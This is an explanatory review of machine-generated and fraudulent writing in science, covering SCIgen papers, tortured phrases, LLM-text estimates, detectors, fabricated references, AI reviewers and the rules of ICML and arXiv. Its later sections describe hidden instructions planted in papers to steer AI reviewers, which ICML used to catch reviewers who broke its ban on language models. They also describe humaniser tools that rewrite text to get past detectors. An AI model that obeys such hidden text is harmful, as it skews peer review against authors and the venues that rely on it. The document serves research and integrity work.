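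According to Labbé, the journalist Shuyang Chen found that academics used the papers mainly to meet publication targets set by Chinese administrators. Cabanac and Labbé found that some submitters had replaced SCIgen's invented references with genuine ones, so that the papers added to real researchers' citation counts. Cabanac told the magazine Proto (2022) that dishonest journals also use generated papers to make it look as though they have been publishing for years.

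These papers are evidence of deception about authorship and of what happens when institutions count publications without reading them. They do not involve persuading anyone. Unlike a propagandist, who needs readers, someone who submits a SCIgen paper is better off without them, because an attentive reader may report the paper.

### Tortured phrases

Fraudsters can also start from somebody else's paper. Publishers check submissions for copied text, so some authors run the original through a paraphrasing tool that replaces words with synonyms. The tool does not recognise technical terms, so it replaces those too. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) found "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise, and named such substitutions in the title of their paper, *Tortured phrases*. In one paper, random forest, a machine-learning method, became "irregular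 timberland".

They searched for 30 such phrases in May 2021 and found the most matches in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, a journal published by Elsevier. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 108 days in early 2020 to 25 days in early 2021. One of its papers, on nursing after heart-valve surgery, included a circuit diagram of a water-leak detector from an electronics website, along with a garbled version of the website's explanation of the circuit.

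Cabanac and colleagues suspected that language models might be involved, so they ran a detector for GPT-2's output on 389 abstracts that the journal had accepted within 30 days. It gave 81 per cent of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3 per cent of some 139,000 abstracts from Elsevier journals in general. But machine translation could also raise the scores. None of 50 well-edited abstracts from other journals scored that high at first, but ten did after Google Translate translated them into Chinese and back. The scores are good evidence that something was wrong at the journal, but they don't show whether the cause was GPT-2 or translation or paraphrasing software. The researchers said they had no definitive proof and called for an investigation.

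Cabanac also built the Problematic Paper Screener, which checks 130 million papers every week for tortured phrases and other signs of trouble, according to The Conversation. People still have to check what it finds. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper about the problem, says the screener will probably flag it too because it quotes so many tortured phrases.

SCIgen papers are a tiny part of scientific fraud. Publishers estimate that about 2 per cent of submissions to most journals are probably fake, according to an article quoted by Rogue Scholar (2025). That is 20,000 per million, compared with 75 per million for SCIgen papers, although the first figure counts submissions and the second counts published papers. Many of the fakes come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or worthless papers, and these are harder to spot than SCIgen papers.

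### Generated reviews

In *Your Paper has been Accepted, Rejected, or whatever*, Bartoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2016) tried to generate fake peer reviews rather than fake papers. Their program took sentences from 168 real reviews and replaced the technical terms with terms from the paper under review, so a complaint about a cache could become a complaint about a vaccine. It then dropped sentences whose tone did not fit the desired verdict and joined five of the rest, with a typical opening sentence first and a typical closing one last.

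In the first of two tests, 16 people saw a paper's title and ten short reviews, and judged whether each looked like a real review of that paper. Half the participants were professors, postdocs or PhD students. Overall, participants accepted about 30 per cent of the program's reviews as genuine, compared with about 85 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of those from a cruder program. Experienced participants accepted fewer of the fakes than novices did.

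In the second test, 13 people saw a paper's title and three reviews with their verdicts, then decided whether to accept the paper. Real and generated reviews disagreed in 52 cases, and participants sided with the generated review in 13 of them, or 25 per cent. They named a generated review as the most influential in 26 per cent of all cases.

Bartoli and colleagues concluded that they had manipulated the outcome in about one case in four, but their test cannot show that much. Nobody judged the same papers without the generated reviews, so some of the 13 decisions they counted might have been the same anyway. A coin toss would have matched the generated review in about 26 of the 52 cases. The participants had not read the papers, whereas a real editor could check a review against the paper. The sample was also small. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 15 to 38 per cent if all 52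 decisions were independent, but they were not, because only 13 people made them.

Bartoli and colleagues called the assessment preliminary and expected any decent editorial process to catch their fake reviews. They were more worried about reviewers who would rather not read the paper and publishers who want to appear to review submissions. They also suggested that conference organisers could insert generated reviews into a committee's discussions to see whether anyone noticed.

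## Measuring machine-written text in papers and reviews

Labbé's word counts could identify a single SCIgen paper, but one paper seldom contains enough evidence to show whether a language model wrote it. Across a million papers, an increase in the words that models favour is noticeable, and researchers can use it to estimate how much text came from models without judging any single document.

A scientist with weak English might ask a model to polish finished paragraphs, a busy one might have it draft them from a few notes, and a dishonest one might have it invent results or references. Most of the methods below cannot reliably distinguish polishing from drafting, and word counts cannot detect invented results or references at all.

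### The share from a single word

Suppose a word appears in a proportion *h* of human-written abstracts and a proportion *m* of machine-written ones. If a share *s* of a collection is machine-written, the word will appear in a proportion *p* of the whole:

$$p=(1-s)h+sm,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{p-h}{m-h}$$

If a word appears in 10 per cent of human-written abstracts, 40 per cent of machine-written ones and 16 per cent of this year's, then the machine-written share of this year's abstracts is (16 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 20 per cent. With that share, 1,000 abstracts would include 80 containing the word among the 800 human-written ones and 80 among the 200 machine-written ones, for a total of 160, or 16 per cent.

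Researchers can estimate *h*, the percentage of human-written abstracts that contain a given word, from papers published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The equivalent percentage for machine-written abstracts, *m*, is harder to estimate because nobody knows which models authors used or what they asked for. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) report in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33 per cent. If 60 per cent of machine-written abstracts contain "these", the machine-written share of all abstracts is 17/27, or 63 per cent; if 80 per cent do, the share is 36 per cent. The word can establish only a minimum share, which is 17/67, or 25 per cent, because *m* cannot exceed 100 per cent.

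### Generating reviews for comparison

One solution is to generate machine-written text and measure *m* directly. Liang, Izzo and colleagues did this for peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). They gave a language model real papers and the instructions given to human reviewers, then compared its reviews with human reviews from the 2018 to 2022 meetings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference.

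For every adjective *t*, they measured how often a sentence contained it in human reviews ($h_t$) and in generated ones ($m_t$). The probability of a human-written sentence *x* containing exactly the adjectives it does is then

$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}h_t\prod_{t\notin x}(1-h_t)$$

The probability *Q*(*x*) for machine-written sentences has the same form, with $m_t$ in place of $h_t$. The program then looks for the share *s* that makes the whole collection of sentences most probable, which means maximising

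$$\sum_i\log\big((1-s)P(x_i)+sQ(x_i)\big)$$

If "meticulous" appears in one in 10,000 human-written sentences and one in 200 machine-written sentences, it is 50 times as likely to appear in a machine-written sentence as in a human-written one. The larger the share of sentences in a collection that contain the word, the higher the estimate of *s*. If the calculation uses only one adjective, it gives the same answer as the simple formula.

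The method assumes that adjectives occur independently of one another, which they don't, so Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures of human and machine-written text in which they knew the machine-written share. Its errors stayed below 1.8 percentage points on ICLR reviews and 2.4 points on reviews from a robotics conference.

The estimated share of machine-written sentences in ICLR peer reviews rose from 1.6 per cent before ChatGPT to 10.6 per cent in the reviews for 2024. Estimates for three other AI conferences in 2023 ranged from 6.5 to 16.9 per cent, while reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant rise. Estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, which is consistent with reviewers using ChatGPT when short of time but does not prove it.

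When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the grammar and typing errors in human reviews, the estimate hardly changed. But the method did count text as machine-written when a model had expanded it from a reviewer's outline. The 10.6 per cent therefore leaves out light polishing but may include text from many reviewers who read the paper and formed their own opinion of it.

### Excess vocabulary

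In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of machine-written text without generating any themselves. They borrowed the idea of excess mortality, the difference between deaths in a pandemic and the number expected from earlier years. Using 15 million biomedical abstracts, they predicted each word's frequency in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared the prediction with the actual frequency.

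"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Earlier jumps in vocabulary mostly involved nouns for new subjects, such as "ebola" or "coronavirus". The 2024 jump involved 379 style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, and no new research topic explains why scientists in every field would suddenly start using words such as "showcasing".

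Kobak and colleagues then counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a given set. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of 2024 abstracts.

That minimum turned out to be far too low, partly because many machine-edited abstracts would have contained one of the words anyway and so add nothing to the excess. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak corrected for this in 2026 by setting *m* to its maximum of 1:

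$$s\ge\frac{p-h}{1-h}$$

They also chose a set of words large enough that nearly every machine-edited text would contain at least one, which brings the true *m* close to 1 and the minimum close to the real share. Suppose 60 per cent of papers would normally contain a word from the set and 95 per cent now do. The excess is 35 points, but only 40 per cent of papers would normally lack such a word, so the estimated share is 35/40, or 87.5 per cent.

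The newest estimates come from Holzwarth and colleagues, who applied this method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They found signs of language model use in 19 per cent of papers from 2023, 52 per cent from 2024 and 77 per cent from 2025. In December 2025, the share was 89 per cent for papers and 68 per cent for abstracts alone.

The 89 per cent figure includes any paper in which a model edited a main section enough to leave a marker word, so it does not mean that models wrote nine-tenths of the literature. In random 255-word extracts from the same month, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections. Much of this use is probably polishing. The 2025 estimate was 37 per cent for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72 per cent for the rest. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may also be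 better at deleting words that sound like ChatGPT, in which case the gap in actual use is smaller.

The weakest assumption is that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend until 2025. People may have picked up words that models use often from reading their output, or started to avoid "delve" out of embarrassment. A moderate change would not overturn the result. In the example above, if people's own habits had raised the expected figure from 60 to 70 per cent, the estimated share would fall from 87.5 to 83 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70 per cent of respondents in mid-2025 used language models to help with writing.

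### The reviews of ICLR 2026

ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can analyse them. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspicious of some wordy feedback, offered a reward to anyone who would scan the whole conference. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, took up the offer and screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

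Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that Pangram's detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half. It classed most of the text as AI-generated in 9 per cent of the papers. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained their own detector and got a similar figure for the previous year's conference, about 20 per cent. For reviews at *Nature Communications*, they got 12 per cent in 2025. Their detector found almost no AI-generated reviews at either venue in 2022 and 2023. However, all the AI-generated reviews in their training data came from one model and one style of prompt.

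A different detector gave a very different answer. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, compared the points a review makes with those in several generated reviews of the same paper. Models tend to raise the same points as one another, while people raise more unusual ones, even if a model later polishes their prose. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, the two detectors gave these results:

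| Detector | Fully machine-written | Human, polished by a model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors place most reviews in the two categories that involve a model, but their estimates of the share that is fully machine-written differ almost fivefold. Sem-Detect's 5 per cent is probably too low, because in tests the detector missed about a third of fully machine-written reviews from models that were not in its training data. Correcting for that would raise the figure only to about 8 per cent.

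Pangram's figure of 21 per cent probably overstates how many reviewers let a model judge the paper for them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models expand the main points of human reviews into full text. Pangram's detector labelled more than 90 per cent of the results as fully AI. The 21 per cent may therefore include many reviewers who supplied the opinions and had a model draft the text.

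Authors' complaints offer a partial check on detectors of AI-generated reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a search of 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 submissions found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram's detector had flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. But authors are most likely to complain about blatant cases, such as a review that cites papers that don't exist, so the agreement is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy on borderline ones.

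### Judging a single review

A detector that is accurate enough to estimate the total amount of machine-written text may be too inaccurate to judge individual reviews, which a conference must do if it wants to punish reviewers. Some detectors run the text through a language model and measure how predictable its words are, since generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Developers train others on large collections of human and machine-written examples, as OpenAI did with the GPT-2 detector that Cabanac and colleagues later tried on an Elsevier journal.

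Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on human reviews from 2017 or earlier and on versions that models had generated, expanded or polished. The two commercial detectors did best. Pangram's caught 98.3 per cent of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero caught 95.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the human ones. When a model had only polished a human review, Pangram's detector flagged it as fully AI-generated 3.1 per cent of the time, and GPTZero did so 3.4 per cent of the time.

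At such rates, the number of innocent reviewers accused depends on how common the offence is. Suppose that models wrote 2,000 of 10,000 reviews, and that people wrote 4,000 unaided and 4,000 using a model to polish their text, which the conference allows. GPTZero would catch 1,916 of the machine-written reviews. It would also flag 40 of the unaided reviews and 136 of the polished ones, so 176 of the 2,092 accused reviewers would be innocent.

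If models wrote only 2 per cent of the reviews, the same detector would correctly flag 192 machine-written reviews and wrongly flag 216 human-written ones. Its error rates would be unchanged, but there would be far fewer machine-written reviews to detect and more human-written ones to flag by mistake.

| Detector | Machine-written share | Offenders caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
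|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 20% | 1,916 | 176 | 8% |
| Pangram | 20% | 1,966 | 124 | 6% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 192 | 216 | 53% |
| Pangram | 2% | 197 | 152 | 44% |

In this example, all the innocent people Pangram flagged had used a model to polish their reviews. Under a complete ban on AI, they would have broken the rules. The problem would then be missed violations rather than false accusations, because Pangram labelled about three-quarters of polished reviews as human.

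Reviewers can also disguise their text with a "humaniser", a tool that rewrites machine-written prose to get past detectors. After this rewriting, Pangram's detector labelled only 44.6 per cent of generated reviews as AI, down from 100 per cent, though it labelled another 48.2 per cent as mixed. The three free detectors in the test caught none. GPTZero still caught most of the generated reviews, but it also flagged 65.6 per cent of the human reviews that a model had polished and the humaniser had then rewritten. Reviewers who had followed the rules but used a humaniser because they feared an accusation would have made one far more likely.

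Whole papers are in principle safer to judge than reviews, because a detector can examine many passages. If each of 20 polished passages independently had a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of ten or more false alarms would be less than one in ten billion. But an author whose style triggers one false alarm may well trigger others. Saha and colleagues had no evidence on how often that happens.

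### References to papers that do not exist

A reference is easier to check than a writing style because the paper it names either exists or doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers" in The Lancet in May 2026. Their program checked 97.1 million references in open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

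The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a study that counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The researchers used AI to set aside harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles. They found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. The rate began to climb steeply in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The proportion of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

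Language models are the most likely cause of the rise in fabricated references. They are known to invent references, and the fabricated ones fit the citing paper's topic and named real researchers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. The timing fits less well, since the rise began about 19 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days a paper usually takes to be published, but that accounts for at most seven months of the gap. Slow adoption could explain the rest, because most biomedical papers from 2023 showed no sign of language model use.

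The team did not rule out other causes, including changes in what the databases index and more activity by paper mills. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal. These papers contained 15 fabricated references in total and covered topics as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills may also use language models. Invented references were not new, since SCIgen had been producing them since 2005.

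The audit found fabricated references in one paper in 277, or about 0.4 per cent, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of language models in 89 per cent of similar papers a few weeks earlier. Even if models produced every fabricated reference, the audit detected none in more than 99 per cent of the papers that used models. The audit measured fabrication narrowly, because it could not count invented data or real papers cited for claims they do not support. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

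### What authors and reviewers admit

Asking people directly would avoid these inferences if they answered honestly. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1 per cent, disclosed using AI. Yet 70 per cent of the 5,114 journals in the study had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. AI use grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without.

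The analysis later appeared in *PNAS*. Authors disclosed AI use in only one in 40 of the papers where He and Bu suspected it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), though disclosure had risen to 0.43 per cent of papers by early 2025. Authors may fear that readers will think less of their work. Some may also believe they have nothing to declare, because certain publishers exempt "light editing" without defining its limits. Bradford criticised this vagueness in *The Scientist*.

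Authors disclose AI use somewhat more often when they submit a paper. The rate was between 3.3 and 5.7 per cent for manuscripts sent to the JAMA and BMJ groups of medical journals, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog summary of two research letters. In the JAMA group, 68 per cent of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language.

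People admit much more in surveys, where an answer has no consequences for their paper. Shen and Wang cite a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half had used AI tools while reviewing. That is close to the proportion of ICLR 2026 reviews in which Pangram's detector found some AI use, but the survey counted people rather than reviews. A reviewer who used ChatGPT for one review in ten would count as a user in the survey but add only one AI-assisted review to the conference's total.

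### Counting submissions

Editors often cite the growing number of papers as a sign of machine writing. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about twice as many submissions as the year before. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that the reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 members.

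AI conferences were growing about as fast before ChatGPT existed as they have since. Liang and colleagues' data show that the number of ICLR reviews rose 165 per cent between 2018 and 2020, from 2,930 to 7,772, and 171 per cent between 2024 and 2026, from 27,992 to 75,800. More people entered the field in both periods, and researchers often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, so some submissions are not new papers.

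The number of papers per author would be better evidence than the total, which could double just because there were twice as many authors. A rise in papers per author would make language models a more plausible explanation, though larger teams and pressure to publish could also cause it.

Machine writing can also add to editors' work without increasing the number of submissions. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles "sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there". An editor who once rejected a careless paper after a page may now have to read the whole paper to find out that it has no substantive argument.

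## Tests of peer review and the rules venues have adopted

A fluent paper that lacks substance can enter the scientific record if reviewers don't notice the problem. Researchers can test reviewers by sending them machine-written papers, as the company Sakana AI and several universities did in 2025 with the venue organisers' permission.

### A workshop paper by an AI system

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses language models to carry out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Given a broad topic, the program proposes ideas and searches published papers to check that they are new. It then writes and runs the code for an experiment. If the code crashes, the program records the error and may try to fix it; otherwise, a second model inspects the charts for faults such as missing labels. The program develops several versions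 at once, concentrating on the most promising. Before writing the paper, it takes the best version through four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see which ones matter.

The team submitted three of these papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, which received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones, and could decline to review them. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance and put it in roughly the top 45 per cent. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

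That paper tested a method for training neural networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method did not help. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57 per cent, so a network could have answered many test questions correctly from memory. The paper also misinterpreted one of its charts and made a claim that another chart contradicted.

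The paper also described its method misleadingly. The method acted on the network's inputs, but a reader could easily think it acted on the "hidden states", the network's internal memory. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 summarised it that way. Another reviewer, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence rating that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

Workshops typically accept 60 to 80 per cent of submissions, while leading machine-learning conferences accept 20 to 30 per cent. Yamada and colleagues thought none of the three papers was good enough for a leading conference. One success in three attempts is also too little data to estimate the program's usual success rate, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. But the experiment used models from early 2025 or before, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

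People also helped by choosing what to submit. The program generated about forty ideas, and the team picked three. The team then ran the program several times on each idea and submitted the best paper from each set, without editing the text. Even if only one run in ten produces an acceptable paper, someone who makes ten runs and can recognise a good result has a 65 per cent chance of having one to submit. A less scrupulous author could submit all ten and leave the reviewers to sort them.

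### AI systems as reviewers

Venues with too many papers and too few reviewers could also have language models write reviews. A study led by Verma gave six OpenAI models 137 papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, along with instructions from the association's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions.

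The comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were typical of all submissions. If the conference had accepted 60 per cent of these papers, o3 and GPT-5 would have been about right, though the other four would still have been far too lenient. Nobody had told the models how selective to be. A lenient reviewer can still be useful if it ranks papers well, because a conference can accept the quarter with the highest scores.

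Ranking doesn't help if the scores reward the wrong things. *LLM-REVal* (2025) cites a study by Ye and colleagues in which AI reviewers gave high scores to papers with little substance. The reviewers also gave too much weight to limitations that authors disclosed, which would encourage authors to disclose fewer.

*LLM-REVal* also cites evidence that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, which makes several AI reviews less valuable than they look. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. All three will miss it about 6 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but 40 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

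Invented results are harder to catch than weak arguments. *BadScientist* (2025) studies fabricated papers under the usual arrangement, in which an AI reviewer reads the submission once and cannot run the experiments. The reviewer may notice contradictory numbers, but it cannot tell whether consistent ones were invented. Human reviewers rarely rerun experiments either.

Text hidden in a paper can also change what an AI reviewer writes, a weakness human reviewers do not share. A dishonest author could use it to get a better review. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested models with hidden instructions shortly before their submission deadline. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models followed the instructions more than 80 per cent of the time.

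AI reviews can also help, at least as an addition to human ones. For its 2026 conference, AAAI had a system built on GPT-5 write one review for each of 22,977 papers, which also received at least two human reviews. The system finished in less than 24 hours, while the same number of reviews would have taken people about 69,000 hours of work at three hours each.

Verma reports that the authors, reviewers and chairs who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful, and preferred them to human reviews for checking technical accuracy and suggesting improvements. About half of the reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI reviews had found problems that people would have missed. However, respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues. About one in seven reviewers and chairs said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, but a survey cannot establish whether those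 changes were improvements without a comparison with similar papers that had only human reviews.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML surveyed its community twice in November 2025 and found it divided over whether reviewers should use language models. The organisers therefore set two policies, Policy A, which banned language models completely, and Policy B, which let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and nobody who strongly preferred B had to work under A. One aim, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, was to respect authors who did not want anyone to give their papers to a model.

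To enforce the ban, the organisers exploited the same weakness that a dishonest author might. In each paper they hid an instruction to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in the review. A person reading the paper would not see it, but a model given the file would usually follow it. Reviewers who pasted in the model's answer would submit both phrases without knowing their significance.

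The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation across all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it. These safeguards protect innocent reviewers much better than a detector that judges writing style.

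In March 2026, ICML announced that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had submitted 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed signs of language model use. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule. Of the 506, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", whom authors had designated to review in exchange for having their own submissions considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to these reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions.

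The organisers punished only people who had accepted a complete ban, so they did not have to decide whether a model had written a review or just polished it.

The 1 per cent figure is a minimum. The trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and it missed anyone who rewrote the model's answer or didn't give the model the file. The figure also cannot be compared directly with Pangram's estimate that models wrote 21 per cent of ICLR's reviews, because ICML counted violations only under Policy A but divided them by the number of reviews under both policies.

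Enforcement harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Co-authors lost a submission because of a review they may never have seen. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so the volunteers who wrote them had wasted their time. The organisers also had to try to replace the reviews they had deleted.

### arXiv's limits on submissions

arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to turn away unsuitable papers. It tightened its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media.

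| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review before arXiv will take them |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

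CERN Courier (2026) quoted Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, as saying that the May ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to nonexistent papers and notes that the model left for the author, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. The rule therefore targets carelessness more than machine authorship, since an author who checks the references and deletes the notes is unlikely to be banned. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

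arXiv introduced the October cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people far above it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. September 2026's submissions also produced nearly 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's by days or weeks.

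In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At the average growth rate of the previous two years, about 2.8 per cent a month, it would have received about 41,500. The cap had no obvious effect on the total, although one month is too little to judge it by.

One reason may be that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Five co-authors taking turns could submit ten papers a month. The cap may also have helped moderators in a way that the total doesn't show. If 300 people had each been submitting ten papers a month, holding them to two each would remove 2,400 papers, or about 6 per cent of September's total. Ordinary growth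 would cancel that out in about two months, but moderators would still have fewer papers to deal with than they would without the cap.

Avasthi (2026) objected that the cap also restricts honest researchers, who can now use AI tools and laboratory automation to get from a question to a result in days. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection by a moderator uses up half of a researcher's monthly allowance. In Avasthi's view, arXiv has made how quickly research enters the scientific record depend on how many hours its volunteers can spare.

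ICML chose a narrower rule against what it calls "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers that differ only slightly. Authors who submit several related papers must cite and discuss each one in the others and give the reviewers copies. If an author does not comply, ICML may reject the offending papers or all of that author's submissions. Someone with five unrelated results can submit them all at once, whereas arXiv's cap would delay the fifth until the third month.

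### Screening by authorship or by quality

Journals have not agreed on whether machine authorship is itself a reason to reject a paper. The main practical argument for screening is that it spares unpaid reviewers from reading papers that may have taken no human effort to write. Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* calls on publishers to run detection tools when papers arrive. ICLR allows authors to use language models but requires them to disclose it, and rejects papers that don't disclose extensive use.

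*Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a public pledge, argues that reviewers normally assume, and are entitled to expect, that authors chose their claims deliberately and are prepared to defend them. Reviewers have less reason to assume this when the prose is mostly machine-written. Those who adopt the pledge decline to review such papers, but the pledge does not recommend that journals reject a paper on this evidence alone.

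Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, argues that editors should reject such papers for poor writing, which they already have the authority to do without proving who or what wrote them. Munger, who edits a journal, had received three requests in two months to review papers that seemed substantially AI-generated. The journals all required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the authors had done so fully. When Munger complained, the editors said they would not act, and some said their publisher had forbidden them to enforce the policy.

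The two approaches are compatible. Munger also thinks it plausible, in the short term, to run every article through Pangram's detector and let journals decide what score they will tolerate. Munger's colleague Drew Dimmery worries that journals would keep using a detector long after it had stopped working well.

There is some evidence that judging by quality already removes most machine-written papers. Newport's *Easy is Overrated* describes a study of one journal's submissions in which editors accepted 3.2 per cent of papers with heavy AI use and 12 per cent of those with little, without knowing which were which. The study cannot show that AI made the papers worse, since weaker researchers may have relied on it more. At these rates, for every 1,000 papers with heavy AI use, a perfectly accurate ban would spare the journal from considering 968 that it would reject anyway, but would also exclude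 32 that its editors would accept.

People disagree mainly about whether those 32 papers should count as a loss. Daniel Greco, who edits and reviews papers, wrote in a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that rejecting an otherwise publishable philosophy paper for AI authorship seemed wrong. Greco had not yet faced that choice, because every paper that looked AI-written had also been bad. Someone who accepts the reasoning behind the reviewers' pledge might answer that a good paper is worth less if its authors cannot defend it.

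Judging by quality depends heavily on desk rejection, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers. Munger estimates that taking a paper through review to a first decision takes about 20 times as long, even without counting the reviewers' own time. Suppose a desk decision takes 15 minutes and full review takes the editor another five hours. A journal that gets 100 papers and sends 75 to reviewers spends 400 hours on them. Now suppose 100 bad machine-written papers arrive as well:

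| How editors handle the extra papers | Editors' hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reject all of them at the desk | 425 | 6% |
| Send half of them to reviewers | 675 | 69% |
| Reject all of them, but need 45 minutes for every desk decision | 525 | 31% |

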